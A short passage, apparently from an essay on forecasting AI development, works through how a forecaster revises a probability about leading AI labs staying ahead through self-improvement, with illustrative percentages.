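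She can also revise q as AI develops. Suppose it is 30% today, and she thinks the gap between the leader and its followers has a 70% chance of growing substantially within two years if self-improvement protects leaders, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If the gap does grow substantially, q would rise to 60% and her forecast in the one-feature example would rise from 28% to 46%. If followers are still only a few months behind, q would fall to about 14% and her forecast to 18%.
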